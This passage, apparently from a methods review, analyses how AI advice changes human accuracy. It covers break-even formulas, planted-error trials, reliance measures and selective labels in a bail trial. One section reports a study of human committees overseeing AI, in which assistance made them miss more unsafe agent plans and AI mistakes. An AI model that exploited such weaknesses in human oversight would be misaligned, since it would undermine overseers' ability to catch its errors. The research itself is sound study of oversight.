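For the hospital, p* = 16 / (4 + 16) = 80%. A wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right answer does good, so the AI must give more than four right answers for each wrong one to help on balance. At 90% accuracy, it gives nine right answers for each wrong one.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a mistake that wrong advice causes is k times as serious as one that right advice prevents, k × L replaces L in the formula. With k = 3, the hospital's break-even accuracy rises to 48 / 52, or 92%, and the same advice does net harm.

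A large loss on AI-wrong cases does not prove that people rely on the AI too much. If the hospital's radiologists had copied every AI answer, their accuracy would have risen from 84% to 100% on AI-right cases and fallen from 44% to 0% on AI-wrong cases. The average effect would have been 0.9 × 16 − 0.1 × 44 = 10 points, which is the AI's accuracy of 90% minus their unaided 80%. They gained only 2 points, so by this measure they ignored too much good advice, even though bad advice lowered their accuracy by 16 points on AI-wrong cases.

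### Two ways of assisting people who check AI outputs

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks resemble the work of overseeing an AI system, such as deciding whether an agent's plan is safe or whether a chatbot is being deceptive. At least three people judged each item under each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's decision.

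The study tested two kinds of assistance. In the first, called Top-N, the language model Sonnet proposed up to three answers with a short reason for each. The screen listed them in random order and did not show how confident Sonnet was. In the second, called iterative subtask delegation, the model Gemini divided the item into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about, and left the rest to the person.

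Committees were right on 62.5% of items without assistance, 61.7% with Top-N and 64.5% with subtask delegation, so on average neither method seems to have made much difference.

Dividing the items by whether the model alone answered them correctly gives a different picture. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items. On these, committee accuracy was 7.3 points higher with Top-N than without it. On the items Sonnet got wrong, committee accuracy was 20.6% with Top-N and 36.7% without, a loss of 16.1 points. The identity gives

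0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 = 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points,

which matches the difference between 61.7% and 62.5%. The break-even accuracy is 16.1 / (7.3 + 16.1), or about 69%, so Sonnet fell short by between three and four points.

Gemini was slightly less accurate, at about 63.4%, but the average effect of subtask delegation was better. On the items Gemini got right, assistance raised committee accuracy by 11.5 points. On those it got wrong, assistance lowered committee accuracy from 36.2% to 21.8%, a loss of 14.4 points. The average effect is 0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 = +2.0 points, again matching the reported totals, and the break-even accuracy is about 56%. The researchers could not afford to test each method with both models, so the better result may come from the method or the model.

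Agreement with the reported totals confirms the arithmetic but does not establish cause, because the identity would hold even if the items had been sorted at random. Shi and colleagues call their results observational. They collected each condition in a separate online study, and their records do not establish that participants were randomly assigned to conditions. People in the Top-N condition may therefore have differed from those who worked unassisted.

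On one dataset, most of the apparent advantage of subtask delegation initially came from the software that processed people's answers. It discarded 25.8% of unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, but only 0.08% of answers given with subtask delegation. The researchers later corrected this.

The strata are also based on the answer each model gave when working alone, which may differ from the advice people saw. On two datasets, the model working alone could search the web but the assistant could not, so an item could count as AI-right even though the assistant offered a wrong answer. Top-N could also include the right answer among its candidates on an item that Sonnet alone got wrong.

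When the candidate Sonnet ranked first was wrong but another listed candidate was right, people seldom chose the right one. Among responses to these items that selected a listed candidate, only 11% were correct on a lie-detection dataset, and 16% on a dataset about which chatbot reply people preferred. People could not see which candidate Sonnet ranked first, so they were not simply deferring to its ranking. With subtask delegation, people often had little left to answer. For example, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks on a dataset about cultural knowledge.

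For oversight, accuracy when the AI is wrong may matter more than average accuracy, because a system that accepts more safe plans but misses more unsafe ones can score well on average and still be a worse safeguard. The committee caught 37% of Sonnet's mistakes unassisted and 21% with Top-N. On unsafe plans from one dataset, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Top-N and to 84.9% with subtask delegation, while accuracy on safe plans rose.

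### How the break-even point varies

The average effects in that study also depend on which tasks the researchers chose. They excluded datasets on which a screening model scored 70% or more, to leave room for people to improve on the AI. This kept the AI's accuracy, p, low. An AI that is right more often could have a positive average effect even if each wrong answer did just as much damage.

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets containing more than 41,000 decisions, on tasks ranging from skin-cancer diagnosis to spotting deepfakes. The AI was right 77% of the time. The paper's estimates imply, by subtraction, that advice raised accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 when it was wrong. On average, advice therefore raised accuracy by about 3.0 points. If those two effects stayed the same, advice would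 break even with an AI that was right about 49% of the time.

| Setting | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong | Break-even accuracy | AI's accuracy | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital example | +4 | −16 | 80% | 90% | +2.0 |
| Shi and colleagues, Top-N | +7.3 | −16.1 | 69% | 65.3% | −0.8 |
| Shi and colleagues, subtask delegation | +11.5 | −14.4 | 56% | 63.4% | +2.0 |
| Berger and colleagues, ten datasets | +5.5 | −5.3 | 49% | 77% | +3.0 |

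The break-even point can also differ between users of the same AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants read radiographs and answered on their own, then could change their answers after seeing the AI's decision and a heat map. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong, so the break-even accuracy was 26%. Students gained about as much from right advice (13.0 points) but lost twice as much from wrong advice (9.6 points), so their break-even accuracy was 42%. These gains may come partly from looking at the image again, which would make both break-even figures too low.

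### When the AI is wrong by degrees

An AI that states probabilities can be slightly or badly wrong, so dividing cases only into right and wrong may be too coarse. In the chest X-ray experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, the AI gave a probability for each finding. An earlier analysis of 140 of the radiologists in that experiment grouped their readings by how far the AI's probability was from the reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100. For each group, it compared the error in the radiologists' own probabilities with and without the AI.

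| Size of the AI's error | Reduction in the radiologists' error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20 | +0.68 | 0.49 to 0.87 |
| 20 to 40 | −1.5 | −2.3 to −0.8 |
| 40 to 60 | −3.6 | −4.9 to −2.2 |
| 60 to 80 | −6.6 | −8.8 to −4.4 |
| Over 80 | −16.8 | −24.3 to −9.4 |

The identity extends to any number of strata, with the overall effect equal to the sum of each stratum's effect multiplied by its share of readings. A small gain on a very common kind of case can therefore offset a large loss on a rare one. Here, the first row rests on 176,130 readings and the last on only 371, which is why the last row's interval is so wide.

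Smaller AI errors were associated with better effects of AI assistance for eight of the fifteen findings, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart, but with worse effects for bacterial pneumonia and consolidation (fluid or other material filling the lungs' air spaces).

The radiologists' error grew by about 3 to 5 points when the AI overstated a probability by 20 to 60 points, but shrank by 2 to 3 points when the AI understated it by the same amount. Radiologists may respond differently to the two kinds of mistake, but the two groups of cases also differ in how likely the patient was to have the finding. For example, an AI can overstate a probability by more than 80 points only if the reference probability is below 20, and understate it by that much only if the reference probability is above 80.

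### AI-wrong cases are often harder

Simply dividing items by whether the AI was right or wrong has the same problem. In the study by Shi and colleagues, committees that did not see Sonnet's advice were right on about 76% of the items Sonnet got right, but on only 37% of those it got wrong. This gap of about 40 points therefore reflects differences between the items themselves.

With Top-N, the figures were 84% on items the AI got right and 21% on items it got wrong, a gap of 63 points. Without assistance, the gap was 40 points. Top-N added 23 points by raising the figure for AI-right items by 7 points and lowering the figure for AI-wrong items by 16.

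In a randomised trial, the hospital's 4-point gain and 16-point loss are both valid effects of showing the advice, because each comes from comparing assisted and unassisted cases within the same stratum. But the 20-point difference between them is not the effect of making the AI wrong instead of right, because the two strata contain different scans. People's unassisted accuracy on those scans limits how much advice can change their accuracy. They were already right on 84% of the AI-right scans, so even perfect use of the advice could add only 16 points. On the AI-wrong scans they were right 44% of the time, so advice could lower their accuracy by up to 44 points.

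This matters when developers improve the AI. Suppose a new version corrects half of the hospital AI's mistakes, raising its accuracy from 90% to 95%. If the effects stay at +4 and −16, the identity gives a predicted average gain of 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 16 = 3.0 points.

However, the newly corrected scans are hard, and people working alone get 56% of them wrong. On the scans the AI originally got right, its advice raised accuracy by 4 points, a quarter of the 16 available. If it also recovers a quarter of the 56 points available on the newly corrected scans, it adds 14 points there instead of 4. The average gain becomes 0.90 × 4 + 0.05 × 14 − 0.05 × 16 = 3.5 points.

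The prediction could also err in the other direction, because the mistakes that remain may be especially convincing or people may check a better AI less carefully. The break-even formula therefore applies only to a particular AI with particular users and cases, and can't be used to determine how accurate the next version must be.

### Experiments that plant the errors

To isolate the effect of the AI being wrong, an experimenter must randomize whether the advice on a given case is right. The experimenter prepares a right and a wrong answer for each case and randomly assigns each participant to see one of them or neither. Each case then has three potential outcomes, C(none), C(right) and C(wrong), and any two can be compared on the same cases.

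| Comparison | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| C(right) − C(none) | the effect of right advice |
| C(wrong) − C(none) | the effect of wrong advice |
| C(wrong) − C(right) | the effect of advice being wrong instead of right |

Few experiments include all three conditions, and their results are easy to confuse. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is an early example, with 457 hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause. They judged two patients without AI, then six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model deliberately given a systematic bias. A random subset of the clinicians also saw explanations of the predictions.

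Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians' accuracy was 4.4 percentage points higher when they saw the standard model's predictions and explanations than when they judged patients without AI. With the biased model, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than without AI, and explanations did not prevent the harm. Because both figures are measured against an unassisted baseline, they estimate the effect of seeing the AI. The standard model also makes mistakes, so the figures do not correspond exactly to the effects of right and wrong advice. The baseline is also limited because each clinician judged only two patients without AI, both before the AI appeared.

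The drop was much larger in another 2023 experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews its design. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer, with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product but that the experimenters had made up. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

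| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The 60-point drop among inexperienced radiologists is the difference between their accuracy with right suggestions and with wrong ones. It is larger than the loss from seeing a wrong suggestion instead of none if right suggestions raised accuracy, as they probably did. For example, if these radiologists would have rated 65% of the mammograms correctly on their own, wrong suggestions would have lowered their accuracy by 45 points and right ones would have raised it by 15. Attributing the whole drop to the suggestions also assumes that the mammograms with wrong suggestions were no harder than the rest.

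A smaller study that Sánchez reviews does include an unassisted comparison. Ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they detected) fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. The AI gave no prompt for these cancers, so a study that counts only wrong suggestions would overlook this harm.

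### Physicians given wrong advice by a language model

In more recent trials, researchers have planted errors in advice from language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside other resources. Half of the physicians received the original recommendations, and the other half received versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

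Three physicians scored each answer, without knowing which group it came from, on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the altered ones, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the participating physician's first-choice diagnosis, the figures were 90.5% and 76.1%, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

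These differences are averages over all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the errors had no effect on the other three, the loss on the cases with errors was about twice as large, at 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 on the first-choice diagnosis. The averages also include physicians who never looked at the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

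Both groups had access to the AI, so the trial estimates the effect of wrong advice compared with right advice. It cannot show whether physicians with flawed advice did worse than they would have alone. It also had no untrained group, as Sánchez points out, so it cannot show that the training failed, since wrong advice might have reduced untrained physicians' performance even more.

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked participants to classify images of fictitious tissue samples by which of two colours was more common. In the third experiment, 165 people classified 60 samples with a simulated AI that made systematic errors, and 78 classified them alone. A warning about AI errors gave some protection, but people with the AI still made more mistakes than those without it.

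People could do the task well unaided, and the AI's errors were easy to notice, so it is striking that people followed them at all. High unaided accuracy also makes a negative average effect almost inevitable. If people are right 95% of the time alone, right advice can raise accuracy by at most 5 points, while wrong advice can lower it by as much as 95. Unless people ignore nearly all wrong advice, the break-even accuracy will be close to 100%.

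A study can also choose cases that a real AI gets wrong instead of inventing errors. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with software that highlights signs of autism in children's medical records and suggests a diagnosis. Twenty-one clinicians each reviewed four records, two with the software's help and two without. For each record, some clinicians had help and others did not, so the study has both assisted and unassisted decisions on the same cases.

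Trainees were right on 68.75% of decisions when the software was right and on none when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right on 56.25% and 66.67%, respectively. The reported percentages imply that the trainees' 0% is based on only four decisions. And because the software's errors were real rather than planted, the records on which it erred may have been harder. Comparing the decisions with unassisted ones on the same records, separately for when the software was right and when it was wrong, would avoid that problem, but with so few decisions any estimate would be very uncertain.

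### What artificial errors distort

Planted errors change how often the AI is wrong, so the average effect in such an experiment is a poor guide to ordinary use. The AI was wrong on half of the cases for the physicians who received altered recommendations, and on 12 of the 40 test mammograms. If the hospital ran a trial in which the AI was wrong half the time, and the effects stayed at +4 and −16, the average would be −6 points instead of +2. To predict the average in ordinary use, researchers should weight the two effects from the experiment by the AI's real accuracy.

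This works only if the effects stay the same, and frequent errors may change them. People who notice many mistakes may stop trusting the AI, so the experiment would understate the harm of a rare mistake by a system they trust. Starting with ten correct suggestions, as in the mammogram experiment, has the opposite effect. The wording of the instructions also matters. In Vicente and Matute's first experiment, people who read that the AI was wrong 20% of the time were less likely to follow its errors than people who read that it was right 80% of the time.

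Planted errors also fall on different cases from real ones. For example, an AI reading a set of scans, half easy and half hard, might be right on 95% of the easy scans and 75% of the hard ones.

| | Easy scans | Hard scans | Average with planted errors | Average with the AI's own errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of right advice | +5 | +25 | +15.0 | +13.8 |
| Effect of wrong advice | −30 | −20 | −25.0 | −21.7 |

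An experiment that plants errors evenly gives easy and hard scans the same weight. But five-sixths of this AI's real errors occur on hard scans, where people were right less often without help, so wrong advice had fewer correct answers to change. The experiment therefore overstates the harm from an average real error. It also overstates the benefit of right advice, because real advice is right more often on easy scans, where people need it less. At the AI's overall accuracy of 85%, the experiment's effects imply an average gain of 9.0 points, while the correct figure is 8.5. Reporting the effects by difficulty, and weighting them by how often the AI errs at each level, would remove the bias.

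An invented error may be easier or harder to detect than a real one. A real error often has a cause in the image or the medical record, such as a shadow that resembles a tumour, and the same feature may mislead the person. If an experimenter attaches a wrong diagnosis to a clear image, the person has a better chance of noticing the conflict. But an error written to be persuasive may mislead people more than a typical mistake would. Most such experiments use past or fictitious cases because planting errors in real care would endanger patients. A wrong diagnosis in these cases harms nobody, so people may check less carefully.

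An organisation with two versions of an AI can avoid some of these problems by randomly choosing which version's answer each person sees. When the versions disagree on a yes-or-no case, exactly one of them is right, so chance determines whether the person sees the right or the wrong answer, and nobody has to invent an error. The result applies only to cases where the versions disagree.

### Measures of reliance

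Many studies report how often people follow the AI rather than how its advice changes their accuracy. Shi and colleagues describe over-reliance as deferring to the model when it is wrong and under-reliance as ignoring it when it is right. Two other measures require people to answer before they see the AI's answer.

| Measure | Cases included | What it counts among them |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | AI wrong | Final decisions that match the AI's wrong answer |
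| Under-reliance | AI right | Final decisions that differ from the AI's right answer |
| Relative AI reliance | First answer wrong, AI right | Changes to the AI's answer |
| Relative self-reliance | First answer right, AI wrong | First answers that the person keeps |

The rates do not show that the AI influenced the decision, although the first two names suggest it did. A physician may make the same mistake as the AI without seeing its advice. To estimate the influence, researchers must compare the rate with how often people reach the same wrong answer when the advice is hidden.

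*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) made this comparison. Thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. Each consultation was randomly assigned to either show the physician an AI assistant's diagnostic suggestions or hide them, and the system logged the suggestions either way. The paper lists the company that makes the assistant among its affiliations.

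| | Suggestion shown | Suggestion hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |
| AI right: physician's first diagnosis did not match the right suggestion | 16 of 89 (18%) | 26 of 73 (36%) |

Physicians who saw a wrong suggestion gave it as their first diagnosis 57% of the time, compared with 40% for physicians who could not see it. The 57% therefore overstates over-reliance, because it includes mistakes that physicians also make without seeing the suggestion. After adjustment for differences between physicians and cases, seeing the wrong suggestion raised the rate by 17.0 points, with an interval from −2.7 to 36.8, so the data are consistent with a large effect or with none.

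The second row has the opposite problem. Physicians missed the right diagnosis twice as often without the advice as with it, but the under-reliance rate of 18% makes it look as if they failed to use good advice.

Even this comparison is slightly imperfect because, as with a chatbot, the assistant's suggestions depended on the conversation and could also change it. The assistant might therefore be wrong in a consultation under one condition and right in the same consultation under the other. It was wrong in similar shares of consultations, 36% when physicians saw its suggestions and 39% when they did not, but the kinds of consultation it got wrong could still differ. A system that gives its answer before the person starts work avoids this problem.

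Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance include only cases where the person first disagreed with the AI, so they leave out mistakes that the two shared. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people who first disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in 34% of cases where it was right and kept their own in 80% of cases where it was wrong.

Someone who ignored all advice would score 0% on the first measure and 100% on the second, so the second figure can be much higher even if people can't tell right advice from wrong. How often people switched is more informative. They switched 34% of the time when the advice was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong, so they could tell the two apart, though not very well.

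The two kinds of disagreement were not equally common, so the rates must also be weighted by how often each kind occurred. In every 100 cases, the AI correctly contradicted the person's first answer about 21 times and wrongly contradicted it about 13 times. Switching at the rates above would correct about seven answers and spoil about three. These figures assume that people would not have changed their minds without advice, and that giving a first answer did not make them more reluctant to change it.

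Researchers can compute similar measures from accuracy alone when a trial doesn't collect first answers. One measure is the gain in accuracy on cases where the AI is right, divided by the largest possible gain, which is the share of those cases that people get wrong unassisted. The other is the loss in accuracy on cases where the AI is wrong, divided by the largest possible loss, which is the share of those cases that people get right unassisted.

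| | Share of possible gain | Share of possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital example | 4 / 16 = 25% | 16 / 44 = 36% |
| Shi and colleagues, Top-N | 7.3 / 23.7 = 31% | 16.1 / 36.7 = 44% |
| Shi and colleagues, subtask delegation | 11.5 / 22.4 = 51% | 14.4 / 36.2 = 40% |

Unlike the raw effects, these ratios account for how much room each stratum had to improve or worsen. By this measure, committees using Top-N adopted more of Sonnet's mistakes than of its correct answers, while committees using subtask delegation adopted more of Gemini's correct answers than of its mistakes. The ratios describe net changes, so for a yes-or-no question they equal the share of decisions that switched to the AI's answer only if seeing the advice never pushed anyone away from that answer.

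## When the outcome or the person's response cannot be observed

The measures in the previous section all need a reference answer for every case. A panel can supply one for an X-ray whatever the radiologist decides, but at a bail hearing the judge's decision determines whether anyone learns the answer. The Dane County trial shows how much researchers can estimate when many answers are missing.

### The trial and its missing outcomes

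The recommendation the judge saw came from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). It scores an arrested person from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing a court date and on the risk of committing a new crime, and it flags a raised risk of violent crime. The scores do not use race or gender. A fixed formula combines the scores with other information, such as the type of charge, to recommend either a signature bond or cash bail.

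*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial in which court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave the judge a printout only for the even-numbered ones. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the lawyers about the person's job, family and time in the county. The analyses published so far cover 1,891 people, counting only each person's first hearing.

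If the judge gives a signature bond, the court later finds out whether the person returned and stayed out of trouble. Nobody learns what the person would have done on a signature bond if the judge sets cash bail instead, because some people stay in jail when they cannot pay, and those who do pay have money at stake and may behave differently.

This is the selective labels problem, in which the decision that researchers want to evaluate also determines which cases have a reference answer. It is common outside the courts. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a company that made very small loans. The company had repayment data only for applicants its officers had approved.

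Scoring only the cases with a known outcome would be misleading. For example, a judge who gave signature bonds to the ten safest people each month and set bail for everyone else would look almost perfect.

### Why the unknown share cancels

The judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits a crime, or by imposing cash bail on someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond. The court observes only the first kind of error. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can still measure the difference in total errors between the two arms. Suppose each arm has 100 hearings, with these results.

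| | Unassisted | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new crime | 57 | 54 |
| Signature bond, new crime | 18 | 20 |
| Cash bail | 25 | 26 |

Let g be the number of people in each arm who would behave well on a signature bond. Nobody knows g, but it is the same in both arms, apart from chance, because the case number determined who went into which. In the unassisted arm, 57 of these people received a signature bond, so the judge set unnecessary bail for the other g − 57. In the assisted arm, the judge set unnecessary bail for g − 54. Total errors are therefore

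unassisted: 18 + (g − 57)

assisted: 20 + (g − 54).

Subtracting the first from the second gives 2 + 3 = 5 for any value of g, so the recommendation added five errors per 100 hearings.

The error rate in each arm remains uncertain. At least 57 people would behave well, because that many did in the unassisted arm, and at most 80 would, because 20 people in the assisted arm committed crimes. The unassisted error rate could therefore be from 18% to 41%, and the assisted rate from 23% to 46%, but the assisted rate is always 5 points higher.

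In general, let u be the share of all defendants who receive a signature bond and behave well, and v the share who receive one and commit a crime, with subscripts 1 for assisted and 0 for unassisted. Then

difference in error rate = (v₁ − v₀) − (u₁ − u₀).

If an unnecessary bail order is k times as serious as a release that leads to a crime, the second bracket is multiplied by k, and the unknown share still cancels.

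D'Amour points out that this difference combines two figures that many organisations already track, the share of cases accepted and the share that are accepted and go wrong. With equal weights, the formula becomes

difference in error rate = 2 × (change in v) − (change in the share given signature bonds).

In the example, this is 2 × 2 − (−1) = 5. Each extra crime counts twice because, if the judge releases the same number of people, it also means one fewer release of someone who would have behaved well.

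### What the trial found about the judge

In Dane County, the judge gave signature bonds at 74.8% of hearings without the PSA and 74.4% with it. The share of defendants who received a signature bond and then committed a new crime was 1.9 percentage points higher with the PSA, so by the formula, the error rate was 2 × 1.9 + 0.4 = 4.2 points higher.

*Replication Codes for Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, the code and output Shin published to accompany the paper, also gives estimates that adjust for defendants' characteristics. The total is again 4.2 points, with a standard error of 3.6 and a 95% interval from about −2.8 to 11.2. Additional releases that led to a crime account for 1.8 points, and additional unnecessary bail accounts for 2.4. Because both parts are positive, no choice of weights would make the estimate favour the PSA, but neither part is statistically significant.

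Ben-Michael and colleagues describe the judge's error rate as unchanged. The interval is consistent with no change, but also with a substantial increase. A benefit of more than about 3 points is unlikely. The data are also interim. According to Shin, they include half of the trial's observations and half of the follow-up period for those observations, and the researchers use them to illustrate methods, not to draw conclusions about the PSA.

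### When the cancellation fails

The cancellation requires g to be the same in both arms, so the first condition is that defendants do not differ systematically between them. In Dane County, a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and nobody else knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either arm.

The other condition is that showing the judge the recommendation affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's choice between a signature bond and cash bail. Ben-Michael and colleagues call this single-blind provision, because the defendant does not know whether the judge saw the PSA. The condition fails if the judge tells a defendant about a high risk score and the defendant behaves more carefully as a result.

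Imai and colleagues mention that the formula can also fail because the PSA may influence other conditions the judge attaches to release, such as monitoring. Suppose the judge in the example gives signature bonds to the same 75 people in both arms, but in the assisted arm also orders monitoring, which deters two of the 18 who would have committed a crime. Crimes fall from 18 to 16, and the number who behave well rises from 57 to 59. The formula gives (16 − 18) − (59 − 57) = −4, or four fewer errors, even though the judge's choice between the two kinds of bond did not improve.

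The method also assumes that a recommendation on one case does not affect decisions on later ones, which may not hold in this trial, as discussed under experimental design. Its main advantage over methods that predict the missing outcomes from court records is that it does not assume researchers know everything the judge knew. A judge may set bail because of something said at the hearing that is not in any record.

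### Why the PSA alone can only be bounded

The trial had no arm testing whether the PSA would do better without the judge, but staff calculated its recommendation at every hearing, so researchers can compare it with what the judge did.

| PSA recommendation | Judge's decision | Unassisted arm | Assisted arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
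| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
| Total | | 943 | 948 |

In the unassisted arm, cases where the judge and the PSA agreed do not affect the comparison, because both were right or both were wrong. Where the PSA recommended bail and the judge gave a signature bond, the court saw whether the person committed a crime. For the remaining 89 people, 9.4% of the arm, the PSA recommended a signature bond and the judge set bail, so the court could not see what they would have done on a signature bond. The PSA could have been right about all of them, wrong about all of them, or anything in between. The difference in error rates between the PSA and the judge could therefore lie anywhere in a range about 19 points wide.

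The assisted arm narrows this range because it reveals the outcomes of some people the unassisted judge would not have released. Suppose the PSA recommends a signature bond for 64 people in every 100. The unassisted judge releases 55 of them, of whom 12 commit crimes and 43 do not. The assisted judge releases 57, of whom 11 commit crimes and 46 do not. The two groups of 64 are alike, so in each, at least 12 people would commit a crime if released and at least 46 would not. That leaves six uncertain, compared with nine from the unassisted arm alone and seven from the assisted arm alone.

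The actual estimates for new crimes are below. The ranges in the first row are 95% intervals, which reflect sampling error. The other rows give bounds, which reflect missing outcomes and would be wider if they also allowed for sampling error.

| Comparison, in percentage points | Releases that led to a crime | Unnecessary bail | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with PSA, minus judge alone | +1.8 (−1.8 to 5.4) | +2.4 (−1.9 to 6.7) | +4.2 (−2.8 to 11.2) |
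| PSA alone, minus judge alone | −4.0 to +2.0 | +6.7 to +12.7 | +2.7 to +14.7 |
| PSA alone, minus judge with PSA | −5.8 to +0.2 | +4.2 to +10.2 | −1.6 to +10.4 |

Even if we assume every missing outcome favours the PSA, following its recommendations would have led to more unnecessary bail than the judge's decisions did. The PSA recommended bail at 36% of hearings, while the judge set bail at about 25%. It is unclear whether following the PSA would also have prevented crimes, because the bounds on that effect include zero.

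The preferred option depends on how serious each error is. Ben-Michael and colleagues varied the weight on unnecessary bail, relative to a release that goes wrong, from one-hundredth to 100 times. The data did not favour the PSA alone at any weight in that range. They favoured the judge alone once the weight reached 0.35 when the concern was violent crime, or 1.63 when the concern was missed court dates. At lower weights, the result was ambiguous.

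The same approach works for any rule that researchers can apply to the recorded information, including one that nobody used in the trial. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave the language model Llama 3 the PSA's inputs and asked it to choose between release and cash bail. It too would have set bail unnecessarily substantially more often than the judge did.

### Effects by recommendation

Thanks to silent logging, the table of decisions also gives a valid conditional comparison of how the judge responded to each kind of recommendation.

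| PSA recommendation | Judge set bail, unassisted | Judge set bail, assisted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash bail | 149 of 344 (43.3%) | 173 of 335 (51.6%) | +8.3 points |
| Signature bond | 89 of 599 (14.9%) | 70 of 613 (11.4%) | −3.4 points |
| All hearings | 238 of 943 (25.2%) | 243 of 948 (25.6%) | +0.4 points |

Bail became more common where the PSA recommended it and apparently less common where it did not. The two changes nearly cancelled, so someone who looked only at the last row might wrongly conclude that the judge ignored the PSA. A simple calculation from the counts gives 95% intervals of about 0.8 to 15.8 points for the first change and −7.2 to 0.4 for the second, so the evidence for the first is stronger.

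These figures show that the judge's decisions moved toward the recommendation, but not whether the decisions improved. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated the change in errors separately for the two kinds of recommendation and found no significant effect for either.

Selective labels also limit what a trial can show about AI-right and AI-wrong cases. When the PSA recommends bail, it is right if the person would commit a crime on a signature bond. Because the court observes crimes after release, researchers can compare how many such people the judge released in each arm. To get the effect per AI-right case, they would have to divide the difference by the number of AI-right cases, which is unknown because it includes people who never received a signature bond. In the earlier identity, the trial therefore identifies the products p × τ_right and (1 − p) × τ_wrong, but not p or either effect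 alone. It can show whether correct recommendations helped and how much they contributed to the average effect, but not how accurate the PSA would need to be to break even.

### Four ways to respond to a recommendation

Researchers also cannot observe how the judge would have decided the same case in the other arm. The judge has two possible decisions in each arm, so every hearing belongs to one of four types.

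| Type | PSA hidden | PSA shown |
|---|---|---|
| Always aligned | Judge agrees with it | Judge agrees with it |
| Never aligned | Judge disagrees | Judge disagrees |
| Yielding | Judge disagrees | Judge agrees |
| Contrarian | Judge agrees | Judge disagrees |

As with individual effects, nobody can identify the type of a single hearing. If the judge agreed with a recommendation after seeing it, the hearing could be either always aligned or yielding.

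The types come from the study of medical trials in which some patients do not take their assigned treatment. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) apply them to algorithmic advice, treating the recommendation as the assignment and the person's decision as the treatment taken. They assume that a recommendation can only move a person toward the recommended action, which rules out contrarian cases.

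Under that assumption, researchers can estimate the effect of the advice among yielding cases. On always-aligned and never-aligned cases, the decision is the same with and without the advice, so the advice has no effect on whether it is correct. The whole average effect must come from yielding cases. If y is the share of cases that yield and τ_y is the effect among them,

average effect = y × τ_y.

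The share y is also the rise in agreement, because yielding cases are the only ones on which agreement changes. Therefore

τ_y = average effect / rise in agreement.

The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation at 69.9% of hearings in the unassisted arm and 75.5% in the assisted arm, a rise of 5.6 points with a standard error of 2.0. Accuracy for new crimes fell by an estimated 4.2 points. The estimated effect among yielding cases is −4.2 / 5.6 = −0.75.

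A yielding judge switches from one of two decisions to the other, so each switch either corrects an error (+1) or introduces one (−1). If the PSA is right in a share q of these cases, the average effect is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1. An effect of −0.75 means q is 12.5%, so by this estimate the judge was right to begin with in seven out of eight cases where the PSA changed the decision.

This calculation can be done with selective labels because it uses only the difference in accuracy between the arms. However, it assumes there are only two options. With more options, advice can change the accuracy of decisions that don't match it. For example, a doctor may reject a suggested diagnosis, but seeing it may lead them to think of a third possibility.

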